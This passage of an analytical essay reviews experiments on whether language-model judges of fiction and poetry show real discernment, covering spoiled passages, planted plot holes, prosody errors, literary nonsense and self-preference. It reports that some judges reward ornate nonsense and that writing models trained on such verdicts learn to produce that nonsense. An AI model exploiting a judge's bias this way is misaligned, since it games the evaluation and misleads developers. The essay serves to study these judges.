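All five passages are famous, so the judge may have recognised the author or work and scored it partly on reputation. Moëll looked for such recognition in DeepSeek R1's written reasoning about another set of 30 texts, which ranged from literary novels to posts on the anonymous forum 4chan. The model named the source of six texts, including four of the five literary ones and two well-known pieces of journalism. The four literary texts it named averaged 9.5, while the fifth, from James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*, scored 8. The model may also have recognised Baldwin without writing it down.

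Three of the four recognised literary texts (by Morrison, García Márquez and Woolf) were also in the spoiled-version test, where recognition could have distorted the results in either direction. The spoiled line "Full of a baby's anger" still sounds like *Beloved*, so a judge that scored by reputation would keep the score high, and the drop from the original would look too small. But a generic rewrite may hide the source. The score might then fall because the judge no longer recognised Woolf, for example, and the drop would look too large.

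Moëll argues that the large losses count against pure reputation scoring, because a judge that only matched texts to famous books would have kept giving high marks. But it would have done so only if it still recognised the books after heavy damage. A judge that scored reputation could be expected to produce roughly the pattern found, with small losses for changed words and large losses for a changed voice. Among the versions of *Beloved* shown above, only the most damaged omits the house number, 124. It lost 6.4 points, while the generic-voice version lost 1.7. The most damaged version is also much worse written, so its larger loss doesn't prove that the judge failed to recognise the book, but that remains a possible explanation.

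To separate fame from quality, Moëll wrote five passages in the styles of Morrison, García Márquez, Woolf, Ishiguro and Baldwin, with new characters and settings. Over five runs, the originals averaged 9.3 and the pastiches 7.8. Moëll admits that the pastiches are also worse, so the 1.5-point difference could be due entirely to quality or partly to fame. The scores still show that the judge wasn't just sorting texts into famous and unknown, since the imitation of Morrison averaged 9.0 and that of Ishiguro 5.8.

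Moëll recommends using excellent work by little-known writers. An experimenter could spoil passages from it in the same six ways. If plainer words lower those passages' scores by two points but Morrison's by only half a point, Morrison's score probably fell less because the judge recognized her work.

The experiment also lacks a human baseline, because nobody asked people to mark the 35 texts out of ten, one at a time. If good readers also took off about 0.4 points for plainer vocabulary, the judge's small deduction would look normal. People do miss some kinds of damage. *Shall I Compare Thee to a Machine-Written Sonnet?* (2018) cites a finding that lay readers largely ignore metre when they evaluate poetry. Other researchers have tested spoiled poems on human readers.

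### How many pairs does a test need?

Average losses show how far the scores fell, but not how often a judge put the two versions in the right order. Pairwise comparison measures this directly. Suppose an experimenter spoils 40 different texts and asks the judge which version in each pair is better, putting the original first or second at random. A judge that guesses will get about 20 right, but it may be lucky. The chance that it gets exactly k right is

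C(40, k) / 2⁴⁰

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of 40. Adding up the chances for 26, 27 and so on up to 40 gives 4.0%. Starting from 25 instead gives 7.7%. By the usual 5% standard, then, 26 right answers are enough to rule out guessing and 25 are not.

Twenty-six out of 40 is a low threshold, since it is only 65% correct, or a d′ of about 0.54. Scoring below it doesn't prove that a judge can't tell the versions apart. A judge that is right 65% of the time in the long run will get fewer than 26 in about 43% of such tests, while one that is right 80% of the time will reach 26 in about 99% of them. A score of 14 or lower is as unlikely from guessing as 26 or higher, and would suggest that the judge prefers the spoiled versions.

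The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. Eight spoiled versions of each of five passages also make 40 pairs, but they provide much less evidence than pairs from 40 different texts. If the experimenter tests six kinds of damage, with 40 pairs for each, a judge that only guesses has about a 22% chance of passing at least one test.

Before using seven small models as judges, Nik Khah and Bahreini tested each one on 60 short stories, each paired with a copy that had the same words in random order. A model had to prefer the real story in at least 80% of pairs, or 48 of 60, although 37 would have been enough to rule out guessing.

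All seven judges passed when asked which story was better, scoring 88% to 100%. Only two passed when asked which story was more creative, and both were base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants. Four of the five trained judges scored between 40% and 48%, mostly because they answered "A" whichever story came first. The fifth chose the scrambled text 87% of the time.

Nik Khah and Bahreini think this last judge treated "creative" as meaning "unusual". It picked the scrambled version 87% of the time, too often to be guessing, so it could certainly tell the two versions apart. It also passed when asked which story was better. Its verdicts on creativity are still errors, because hardly any taste finds a story more creative with its words in random order. But they come from misreading the question rather than from an inability to tell a story from scrambled words. A developer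 who had tested the judge by asking which story was better, then used it to grade creativity, would have been badly misled.

When the alternative was an intact story written for a different prompt, the same judges preferred the story that fitted the prompt only 50% to 70% of the time, even with the question they had passed. This is a less serious sign of poor reading, because a story that ignores its prompt may still be the better one.

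### Smaller damage and severe judges

Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Help Me Write a Story*, tried milder damage on 326 very short stories. They deleted a random sentence, swapped two neighbouring sentences, or translated the story into German and back ten times. In one story, a family on holiday asks a stranger to take their picture, and the next sentence is "They obliged." After ten round trips through German, that sentence became "You hesitated."

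Eight models then gave feedback on the originals and the spoiled versions, with instructions to call a text perfect if it had no problems. A quarter of the texts were originals, so if a model called texts perfect at random, 25% of those texts would be originals. For the two versions of an open model called Bloomz, the figures were 24% and 25%. The figure was 40% for GPT-4 and 52% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which makes Gemini look more discerning than GPT-4.

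But Gemini also called far fewer texts perfect: 7% of all texts, against 25% for GPT-4. These percentages imply that GPT-4 reported flaws in about 80% of the spoiled stories and 60% of the originals, and Gemini in about 95% and 85%. Both have a d′ of about 0.6, so Gemini's advantage came almost entirely from reporting flaws more often in spoiled and original stories alike.

A d′ of 0.6 is poor, but the low score is partly due to the test. Deleting a random sentence sometimes removes one the story didn't need, so a model that rates the result perfect may be right. These models are also several generations old.

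Planted damage may be easier to notice than the faults in real drafts. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared feedback on stories damaged in these ways with feedback on unaltered stories written by people. Gemini did markedly better on the damaged stories. The researchers conclude that it can deal with obvious flaws but struggles with subtler ones. If so, a judge could do well on spoiled versions and still judge ordinary mediocre stories poorly.

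### Planted plot holes

In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) plant a contradiction in a story. A language model divides the story into three acts and lists facts established in the first. It chooses one that matters to the plot but isn't essential, and rewrites the story as if that fact were false. A program then joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. If the hero is an only child in the first act, for example, a brother may appear in the third.

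The result doesn't always contain a contradiction, because the rewritten acts may fit the original opening. So a model checked each story five times, with the altered lines marked, and the researchers kept the story only if the model found a contradiction at least four times. At least three people then judged each remaining story. They accepted 207 of about 300, rejecting nearly a third of the plot holes that had passed the automatic check. This is a reason to be cautious about experiments that rely on automatic checks alone.

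The test mixed the 207 stories with 207 unaltered ones, mostly fairy tales, myths and legends averaging 731 words. The task was to say whether each story contained a continuity error, so guessing would score 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 76%, OpenAI's o1 up to 71%, GPT-4o 64% and Llama 3.3 70B 57%. Nine students of English, who read a sample of 50 stories, also scored 76%. Letting a model reason for longer rarely helped, and o1 did slightly worse with more reasoning.

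The students mostly overlooked details, while the models often reported plot holes that weren't there, for example because a character was bluffing or because something magical happened in a fairy tale. Part of the difference was therefore in severity, but severity alone doesn't explain taking a bluff for a contradiction, which is a misreading of the story.

Models did much worse on longer stories. On a set averaging about 2,700 words, the best model scored 61% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 56%. Later, *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) used the original set of shorter stories for training and reported a starting accuracy only slightly above 50%. Models have improved greatly since early 2025, so these scores are not an estimate of what the best judges can do at the end of 2026.

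The experiment is a fact test, since the models had to identify whether a contradiction existed, not choose the better version. A judge might find a plot hole when asked about one but overlook it when scoring a story out of ten. Or it might detect the hole and reasonably treat it as unimportant, as most readers do with Dr Watson's wound. An experimenter could give the same judge both tasks and check whether it prefers the original in the pairs where it found the contradiction.

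### Broken rules in Tang poems

*Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (Ma, Yao and Haensch, 2025) studied flaws that nobody had planted. Six small open models wrote about 15,000 poems in the manner of the Tang dynasty, whose regulated forms have strict rules for line length, rhyme and tone pattern. The same six models scored the poems from 1 to 5 on several criteria. Two scholars scored 150 poems by the three models that the judges had ranked highest.

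The model judges had rated these three nearly level, but the scholars gave the poems by Alibaba's Qwen an average of 4.53, those by Google's Gemma 3.76 and those by DeepSeek 3.72. Gemma's main weakness was prosody (tones, rhyme and rhythm), for which the scholars gave it 1.72 and Qwen 4.46. Gemma often wrote lines of seven characters when the prompt required five, and one of its Chinese lines ended with the English word "blown". The model judges did not penalise it for such errors.

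A preference for free verse would not excuse the judges, because each had to score prosody separately and knew which form the poet-model was supposed to use. Scoring prosody is closer to checking a fact than to expressing a taste. A reader may enjoy a poem with seven characters per line when the form requires five, but can't truthfully say that it follows the rules.

The judges also agreed with one another more on prosody than on any other criterion. Without the scholars, this agreement would have looked like evidence that the judges had mastered prosody, which is a good reason not to treat agreement among models as a substitute for accuracy.

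The researchers stress one of the weaker pieces of evidence, a slightly negative correlation (−0.18) between the scholars' prosody scores and the judges' scores for Gemma's 50 poems. The scholars gave most of those poems low marks, so their scores varied too little for the correlation to mean much. Across all 150 poems, the correlation was weakly positive (0.20). The difference between 1.72 and 4.46 is more convincing. However, one of the two scholars was also a lead author of the study, and larger models may know the rules of Tang verse much better.

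### Damage that shows up in the probabilities

A language model can also separate originals from spoiled versions without giving a verdict. Zou and Xu (2026), in *Calibrated Surprise*, used 20 passages, 12 in Chinese and 8 in English, by writers including Stephen King and Tana French, and paired each with a spoiled version. A colleague with more than 20 years of professional writing experience spoiled the passages while keeping them readable. The damage was much subtler than scrambling words. A character's believable reaction might become a conventional one, or a well-prepared plot turn might become a formula.

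Zou and Xu then measured how well a small base model, Qwen1.5-7B, could predict each passage. H(X) is its average surprise per token (a word or piece of a word) when it sees the passage alone, and H(X|Y) is its average surprise when it has also read the text that comes before. Their measure of quality is the difference:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

A high value means that knowing the story so far makes the passage much easier to predict. For a passage by the fantasy writer Brandon Sanderson, the earlier text reduced the model's surprisal from 4.53 to 3.81 bits per token, a gain of 0.72. For the spoiled version, the gain was 0.29. The original had the larger gain in all 20 pairs, which would happen by chance about once in a million tries.

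Surprise alone would not have distinguished the originals from the spoiled versions. In the published figures, when the model is given the passages without context, the original is more surprising in 10 of the 20 pairs. The useful information is how closely a passage fits what came before it.

That fit may not be the same as quality. The earlier text was written to lead to the original passage, so any replacement might fit less well, even a brilliant one. The model may also have seen some of the published novels in training, in which case the earlier pages could have cued memorized text. Testing these explanations would require unpublished stories and replacement passages that good readers like as much as the originals.

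No one asked a judge which passage in each pair was better, either. The probabilities differ between the paired passages, but a model may not use that information when it judges them. Similarly, the judge that preferred scrambled stories as "more creative" could tell them from real ones when asked a different question. Other researchers can't easily have a judge compare the passages, because Zou and Xu released only two of the 20 pairs.

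## Do judges mistake ornate wording for good writing?

The judge that Moëll tested lowered its scores by only about half a point when rarer words or imagery were removed from famous passages, so it wasn't simply rewarding ornament. Adding ornament may have a larger effect than removing it. Some critics of model judges suspect that a text can score highly by sounding literary even if its sentences make no sense, and that machine-written stories do well partly for this reason.

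### How machines ornament a story

A caricature of the style that readers associate with language models would have Ruth sell her boat like this:

> The boat was a held breath, a bruise the nettles had been keeping, a small cathedral of rust. Grief stood beside Ruth with its hands in its pockets. And somewhere beneath the silence, the river went on remembering.

The opening uses three metaphors in a row. A held breath is tense, a bruise is sore and a cathedral is grand, and the reader has no time to picture one before the next replaces it. The passage then gives grief, an abstraction, a body. The solemn last line sounds profound, but its meaning is hard to work out because we never learn what the river remembers or why it would matter to Ruth.

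People also write ornate prose, sometimes on purpose. *Dark & Stormy* (2025) analyses entries to the Bulwer-Lytton Fiction Contest, which invites deliberately bad opening sentences. In the contest's "Purple Prose" category, 78% of entries contained a simile. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b wrote such sentences, they overused similes, metaphors and onomatopoeia even by the contest's standards. *LLMs Are Revealing How Low the Bar Is*, an essay about a regional winner of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize, cites the story's nonsensical metaphors as a reason to suspect that a machine wrote it, but concedes that humans also write incoherent ones. The suspicion was unproven when the essay appeared.

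The habits of machine prose also change quickly, so a judge that recognised it by its mannerisms would soon be out of date. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-5.4 uses far fewer dashes than earlier models. It also cites an experiment in which training models to imitate human style cut the detection rate for machine-written creative prose from 97% to 3%.

Ornate prose has serious defenders. Grief with its hands in its pockets isn't a bad image, because it shows grief standing about uselessly, as people do at a sale. Ghosal (2026), in *The Melodrama of AI Authorship*, argues that people who confuse AI writing with features of postcolonial melodrama show a cultural bias. Melodrama states strong feelings that a writer who prefers restraint would leave out, and it has its own traditions and experienced readers. A judge that marked down all lush prose would also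 mark down writers who work in those traditions.

*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) draws on critics who treat obscurity as a merit. The philosopher Roman Ingarden thought that literary works always leave gaps for readers to fill, and the critic William Empson prized passages that hold opposite meanings together. Some recent theorists find aesthetic possibilities even in stuttering and mishearing. On these views, a sentence that is hard to paraphrase may have the effect its writer wanted. It is difficult for a tester to distinguish such a sentence from one that merely resembles it.

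A different complaint is that machine prose is kitsch, meaning that it has a ready-made emotional effect and takes little effort to read. Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) propose in *LLMs Generate Kitsch* that language models produce kitsch systematically because of how developers train them. This would explain why the models' writing often gets good ratings yet can seem hollow. But kitsch makes sense, and anyone who enjoys it has understood it, perhaps too easily. A judge that rewarded it would therefore show poor taste at worst, rather than a lack of discernment.

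### Keeping the ornament and removing the sense

Testing whether a judge understands the ornate prose it likes takes at least three texts. For Ruth's boat, they could be the short plain version, the long version with the nettles, and the scrambled copy of the long version in which she apologises to the weather, under the price, in the nettles' voice. If the judge's scores for the plain, ornate and nonsensical texts are P, O and N, then:

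liking for ornament = O − P

penalty for nonsense = O − N

A judge can like or dislike ornament to any degree without that counting against it. The penalty it gives nonsense measures its discernment. If that penalty averages zero over many passages, the judge's scores don't show that it noticed when the sentences stopped making sense.

Comparing the nonsense directly with the plain text mixes the two quantities:

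N − P = (O − P) − (O − N)

Suppose one judge gives the plain text 4, the ornate text 9 and the nonsense 7, while another gives them 6, 9 and 9. Both score the nonsense three points above the plain text, but the first took off two points for the lost sense and the second took off none. We can see this difference only by comparing the scores for the nonsense with those for the ornate text that makes sense.

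A scrambled copy of a passage keeps the vocabulary, rhythm and grammar of the original, but its metaphors no longer compare anything, so removing the sense also removes some of the ornament. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), which studies the sequences of words that recur in machine prose, concludes that style and meaning are not cleanly separable, which is surely right about metaphor. The copy can still test whether a judge can tell a working metaphor from the same words in a useless order. Leading judges beat chance but struggle to spot expressions that don't work in context, according to *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025).

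The control works better in stories than in poems, because readers of a story can at least agree on who did what. In a Czech experiment, *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), readers rated human-written modern poems about as low for making sense as human-written nonsense poems. Readers might therefore lose little when the sense is removed from such a modern poem.

A judge might also enjoy nonsense for its own sake. An experimenter can check for this by scrambling the same passage in twenty different ways. A reader who loves nonsense verse loves particular combinations of words, and would find some versions funny or haunting and others lifeless. A judge that gave every version the same high score would be responding to the words regardless of their arrangement, which is hard to call a taste in writing. The experimenter can also ask the judge who apologises to whom in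 each version, and see whether it invents an answer.

### A man, rain and a surveillance camera

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested how OpenAI's models react as a text sounds more literary and becomes less intelligible, according to *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a report in The Star by the news agency AFP. He started with three bare sentences: "The man walked down the street. It was raining. He saw a surveillance camera." He asked the models to rate the writing out of ten for literary quality.

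Heilig then made increasingly far-fetched variations with words from categories such as references to the body, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and repeated the tests many times. A mild variation might have the rain run down the back of the man's neck. One of the most extreme began, "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum." The models rated this text highly, and Heilig found that they consistently rated nonsense higher.

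Nobody could say what happens in this sentence, which no longer mentions the man, the street or the camera. Its vocabulary is impressive. *Götterdämmerung*, the twilight of the gods, is the last opera in Wagner's *Ring* cycle. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and the eschaton is the end of the world. A generous reader can find a connection between some of the words, since something that haemorrhages may then pool.

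The effect persisted when Heilig turned on the models' reasoning, even though a model could have discovered that the sentence meant nothing by trying to paraphrase it. The effect also persisted in newer versions of OpenAI's models, which Heilig tested from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4. He suspects that OpenAI taught its chatbot to recognise some phrases from an earlier experiment, so a fair retest would need new ones.

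AFP published neither the scores nor the number of runs, and the experiments it describes cover only OpenAI's models. The larger problem is that the plain text is a weak rival. It is flat on purpose, and a good reader might give it two out of ten. If a model then gives the nonsense eight, we learn that its liking for ornament exceeds its penalty for nonsense, but the penalty could still be substantial. An ornate version that makes sense would settle this. It might read:

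> Rain came down the street ahead of the man, silvering the kerb, and above the pharmacy a camera turned its wet black eye to follow him, patient as a heron.

The nonsense to compare with it would have the same nouns in other places:

> The kerb came down the rain ahead of the pharmacy, silvering the man, and above the heron an eye turned its wet black street to follow him, patient as a camera.

These sentences have the same length and rhythm and almost the same words. A single pair proves little, because scrambling can produce a good phrase by chance, and "patient as a camera" is rather good. But a judge that scored dozens of scrambled passages as high as their originals, on average, would fail the test regardless of how much it liked ornament.

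Even without this control, the high score for the eschaton sentence is hard to excuse. Some readers of experimental poetry who might enjoy it also tend to be demanding about which experiments succeed. A defensible taste is unlikely to regularly prefer whatever contains the most words from Heilig's categories.

Heilig also added nonsense to arguments that the models had to evaluate, and found that it could make their responses more or less favourable. Taste is a much weaker excuse here, because nonsense can't supply a reason for an argument's conclusion. It may reasonably lower the argument's rating by making it harder to follow, but a model that finds the argument better supported after the nonsense is added has made a mistake, even if people respond in much the same way, as Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge suspects.

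If a judge rewards pseudo-literary nonsense, a writing model trained on its verdicts will learn to produce that nonsense. A later judge that learns from the writing model's output may then acquire the same preference. Heilig told AFP that he had found this kind of effect persisting through several versions in his tests.

### Machine stories above *The New Yorker*

Some judges score machine stories above human ones, though this evidence is more contested. The creative-writing part of EQ-Bench, a public benchmark, ranks models by the stories they write from 32 prompts, including one for a noir romance set at Coney Island in 1937. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, scores each story on 22 criteria, such as prose quality and emotional complexity, which are combined into a score out of 100. *Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same rubric to published human stories. GPT-5.2's stories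 scored 83.80, and fiction from *The New Yorker* scored 78.61.

Sui and colleagues consider it implausible that a model writing a story in one go could surpass professionals who revise for months and then have to get past the magazine's editors. They conclude that the rubric misses something, and propose that the missing quality is narrative tension. To measure it, they stop a story after each sentence, from 10% of the way through to 99%, and have a small model, Qwen3-32B, write 100 guesses about how it will end. Another model checks each guess against the actual rest of the story. The unpredictability at that point is the share of guesses that miss:

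no-rate = (number of guesses that don't match) / 100

If 85 of the 100 guesses are wrong, the no-rate is 0.85. The figure for the whole story is the average no-rate across all the stopping points.

| Stories | Rubric score | Average no-rate | No-rate in the last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading language models | 81–84 | 0.630 | 0.215 |
| *The New Yorker* | 78.61 | 0.765 | 0.607 |
| Tell Me a Story (selected amateur work) | 60.89 | 0.693 | 0.311 |
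| StoryStar (unselected amateur work) | 45.81 | 0.656 | 0.375 |

*New Yorker* stories ranked highest on the unpredictability measure, and the models' stories ranked lowest, below those of both groups of amateurs. The difference was largest near the end. With at least 80% of a story revealed, most guesses were still wrong for the *New Yorker* stories but right for the machine stories.

This reversal doesn't show that the judge lacks discernment, because a difference in taste could explain it. The argument assumes that the magazine's fiction is better, which is a reasonable expectation, but the experiment didn't test it. *The New Yorker* publishes a lot of quiet, open-ended fiction. A reader who wants strong feeling, a clear plot and a proper ending could have good reasons to prefer the machine stories.

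The comparison may also be unfair to the magazine. One of the 22 criteria is adherence to instructions, but the *New Yorker* writers weren't responding to EQ-Bench prompts. If all the criteria count equally, a story that scored 0 on that one instead of 84 would lose 3.8 points in the total, and the gap between GPT-5.2 and *The New Yorker* is 5.2 points. We don't know whether the judge scored the stories that harshly, but this criterion alone could account for most of the gap.

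The judge's other rubric results look quite good. It scored *New Yorker* stories about 18 points above the selected amateur stories and 33 points above the unselected ones, which is the order most practised readers would expect. Recognising famous stories may have helped, but a judge that couldn't tell polished fiction from clumsy fiction would have been unlikely to produce gaps that large.

Unpredictability is an odd standard of merit. If a meteor struck the man who bought Ruth's boat, nearly every guess about the ending would be wrong, and the story would be worse. Average no-rates also vary widely among the *New Yorker* stories, from 0.925 for Ludmilla Petrushevskaya's "Poor Girl" to 0.403 for Joy Williams's "The Fellow", which is well below the average for the machine stories. Yet Sui and colleagues, who measure reversals separately, find them frequent in "The Fellow". That seems fair,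 since a guest vanishes in a flood and a dog begins to speak, so a story with a low no-rate needn't be dull.

The endings of the machine stories may be less obvious to human readers than to Qwen3-32B, which probably learned from much the same text as the models that wrote them. To check their measure, Sui and colleagues had five expert annotators rate the tension of six stories, and the rank correlation between these ratings and the no-rate was 0.66. But with only six stories, a random order would match this well about one time in eleven. All six were also machine-generated, so the check couldn't show whether the measure works the same way for human and machine fiction.

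A rubric without a question about tension can hardly show that a judge fails to perceive tension. Sui and colleagues make a more serious accusation. They argue that even when the rubric includes such a question, model judges tend to reward urgent language and explicitly named emotions without checking whether the story really withholds information. This would be the same mistake as rewarding the sound of literary prose. An experimenter could test for it with two versions of a story. The first would conceal until the last line who is knocking at the door, and the second would name the visitor at once but add hammering hearts and trembling hands. A judge that thought the second version kept the visitor's identity hidden for longer would be wrong about a fact. Which version is more exciting is a separate question, since some readers enjoy knowing more than the characters do.

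Sui and colleagues also built a system that plans stories around withheld information. It closed roughly half the gap in unpredictability between machine stories and those in *The New Yorker*, and its stories took the top score on the EQ-Bench leaderboard. So the EQ-Bench judge doesn't seem to mark stories down for tension, and may simply be scoring other qualities.

### Full marks for a hundred stories

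Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi avoided the problem of *The New Yorker*'s reputation in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*. They took 100 human stories from a set of replies to writing prompts and had five language models write another 100. People and a model judge then scored the stories out of 5 on eleven qualities, without being told who had written them. These are some of the average scores.

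| Quality | People, human stories | People, machine stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

People's ratings showed a statistically significant difference on only two of the eleven qualities, authenticity and elaboration, and both differences favoured the machine stories. The judge rated the machine stories significantly higher on all eleven. It gave every machine story a 5 on six of the qualities, including creativity, originality and fluency.

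Preferring the machine stories was not in itself an error, since human raters also gave them higher average scores on ten of the eleven qualities. Most of those differences, however, were small enough to be due to chance. Some of the judge's preferences were also smaller than they look. The human stories' average of 4.90 for creativity, for example, is what 100 stories would get if 90 received a 5 and ten received a 4.

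The identical marks are more worrying. Any experienced reader, however they defined originality, would find some of a hundred stories by five different models more original than others. The judge's marks show no such differences. Still, a judge that gives whole marks may detect differences that its marks don't show. Suppose it assigns a 95% probability to a 5 and 5% to a 4 for one story, but 60% and 40% for another. Its expected marks are 4.95 and 4.60, but if it always gave the most likely mark, both stories would get a 5. An experimenter could recover the difference by recording those probabilities or by asking the judge to compare the stories in pairs.

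An even more direct check would be to damage the machine stories deliberately, by planting contradictions or scrambling their metaphors. If the judge still gave them all full marks, the scale could no longer be the main explanation, because a badly damaged story shouldn't score near the top. If the marks fell, the judge would have shown that it notices at least that kind of damage.

The judge's ordering is easier to assess on the human stories, because their marks varied. Tutone and colleagues compared that ordering with the human one using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two orderings agree on every pair of stories, −1 if they disagree on every pair and 0 if they agree as often as they disagree. The judge's tau was 0.31 for elaboration, its best result, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. If there were no tied scores, these values would mean agreement on about 65%, 61% and 50% of pairs.

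The agreement is weak, and for surprise there is effectively none. But people also disagree with one another about how surprising a story is, and a judge can't closely match scores that are mostly noise. The judge's own marks are more informative. Its marks for creativity followed its marks for elaboration most closely and had no correlation with its marks for surprise. People linked creativity more strongly with novelty, originality and surprise. The judge apparently took "creative" to mean something like "richly worked out", which could favour ornate prose. It may have misunderstood the question more than the stories, as may the judge that took "creative" to mean "unusual" and chose scrambled stories.

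### Do judges favour their own kind?

Tutone and colleagues attribute the judge's preference for machine stories to self-preference, a judge's tendency to give higher scores to text that resembles its own output. The term covers at least two possibilities. A judge might favour stories by the model it is built on, or a style that many language models share.

The narrow kind is easy to mistake for good judgement, because a judge's own stories may really be better. One way to separate the two is to compare its verdict with those of unrelated judges:

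self-preference = (own stories' lead according to the judge) − (the same stories' lead according to other judges)

If a judge scores its own stories one point above a rival's, and judges built on other models put them 0.4 points ahead, the remaining 0.6 points are a sign of self-preference. This calculation will miss any machine-like taste that all the judges share, so it also needs human readers.

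EQ-Bench's judge, one of Anthropic's Claude models, shows no obvious favouritism towards Anthropic's models. In the scores that Sui and colleagues report, it placed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 above Claude Opus 4.6 (82.88) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (82.04). This doesn't rule out self-preference, since an impartial judge might have given GPT-5.2 a bigger lead. But if self-preference helped to put the machine stories above those from *The New Yorker*, it was probably a preference for a style that language models share. The same goes for the full marks that Tutone and colleagues found, which went to stories by five different models.

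A bias towards machine authors doesn't explain the preference either. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports that models favour texts labelled as human-written, and do so more strongly than people do. The judge in the blind comparison saw no labels, so it must have been responding to something in the stories.

One possible explanation is familiarity, since a language model can easily predict text like its own and may score predictable text higher. Tutone and colleagues measured how surprising each story's wording was to the model they used as a judge. The judge tended to give stories with more surprising wording lower marks on all eleven qualities. The relationship was moderately strong even for originality and novelty, so the judge tended to rate a story as more original when its wording was easier to predict. Familiarity doesn't have to explain all of this, because typing errors and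 clumsy grammar are also hard to predict, and the people in the experiment also gave slightly lower marks to unpredictable stories.

Heilig's results fit poorly with the familiarity theory. A phrase about an eschaton pooling beneath a fluorescent hum is hard to predict, and the plain text about the man in the rain should be much easier to guess word by word. A judge that rewarded familiar wording ought to have preferred the plain text. If a single cause explains both results, it is more likely to be a preference for literary style, which Heilig put into the nonsense deliberately and the models that wrote the machine stories learned in training.

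A judge can also prefer its own style and still have perfect discernment. A novelist who writes long sentences may well enjoy reading them and still be able to follow short ones. The preference is an error whatever the judge's taste only when it remains after the qualities that could justify it are gone. This would happen if, for example, the judge ranked a machine-written story equal to a version edited to make no sense, because both sound like its own prose.

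### Machine habits below the surface

Judges might also favour machine stories for reasons that have little to do with wording. Russell and colleagues looked for differences other than wording between human and machine stories. They took 10,272 published short stories and had a model work out a writing prompt for each. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then used those prompts to write stories averaging nearly 5,000 words. Another model compared structured summaries of some of the stories and came up with 304 questions to ask about each story, such as how explicit its theme is and how often it jumps about in time.

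The researchers trained a classifier to tell human from machine stories using only the answers to 257 questions unrelated to style. It reached a macro-F1 of 93.2%. This measure accounts for false alarms and misses in each class and gives the two classes equal weight. Because five-sixths of the stories were machine-made, a classifier that called everything machine-made would be right 83% of the time but have a macro-F1 of about 45%. Using only the 39 questions about style gave 85.8%. Programs that read the raw text scored up to 99.9%, but the result without style shows that machine fiction differs in how it tells a story as well as in its sentences. In a test on stories edited to change their style, the macro-F1 was 93.9%.

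Machine stories tended to explain their themes too much and to follow one tidy plot, with an ending that depends on the main character's choice. Human stories had more moral ambiguity, more jumps in time and more surprises that change the meaning of earlier scenes. They also referred to other works by name more often. The human stories were more varied as well, while those by the five models clustered together. In Ruth's case, the machine habit might produce this ending:

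> Ruth watched the trailer turn the corner, and she understood that it had never been about the boat.

The sentence is plain and makes perfect sense, but it repeats what the search for the key already conveyed. A reader who prefers restraint would cut it, but fables and many Victorian novels state their morals outright, and plenty of good readers like that. A judge that favours machine fiction could therefore be responding mainly to clear themes and orderly plots, and only slightly to ornate wording. An experimenter could test this by showing the judge each machine story beside a version edited to sound human. If the preference disappeared, it was about the wording. Otherwise, it was more likely to be about how the story was told.

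The same research gives some reason to think that models can detect these habits. Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered the questions for all the stories. Its agreement with people on a sample of 240 answers averaged a kappa of 0.84, and it was highly consistent when it repeated the task five times. Judges built on other models might be less accurate. But one could test a judge by asking it such a question about a story and also having it grade the story's subtlety. If it reported that the narrator states the moral outright, then praised the story for leaving the moral unsaid, a taste for ornament or for morals would not explain the contradiction.

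## Do judges notice clichés and copied passages?

A cliché is an expression that has lost its force through overuse. A program can count clichés. *A Data-Oriented Model of Literary Language* (2017) did this in novels, using a list of 6,641 expressions. But a stock phrase may still suit a parody or a dull character.

The joke in Ruth's story, for instance, is a stock one. "Only in water" is the sort of thing a man says about his boat to every visitor for thirty years, and Ruth can repeat it because it was never really his. A brilliant new joke would spoil the passage. A judge that took off marks for staleness would be right that the joke is stale but would miss its purpose in the passage.

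Suppose that in the long version the boat lies in the nettles "like a beached whale" instead of "like an animal that has decided not to get up". The original simile gives the boat a will, which prepares for Ruth's apologising to it. The whale is quicker to picture, and a reader in a hurry might not mind it, so a judge could rank the two versions equally as a matter of taste. But calling the whale a fresh image would be a mistake, because the comparison is common.

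Tolerance of cliché seems to vary among readers. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked people to compare short imitations of famous authors by trained writers and by language models. Readers with a graduate degree in creative writing strongly preferred the human versions, while other college-educated readers leaned towards the machine ones. The more machine-like a detection program rated a text, the less the creative writing graduates liked it. Measurable features of style, above all the density of clichés, accounted for about 16% of that link. After the researchers trained a model on an author's complete works, that share fell to about 1%, and the creative writing graduates preferred the model's versions.

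So a judge that likes a text full of clichés shares that taste with others. To test its discernment, an experimenter has to ask it which phrases in the text are common, separately from asking for a grade, and check the answer against a large collection of writing.

### Stock phrases that belong to machines

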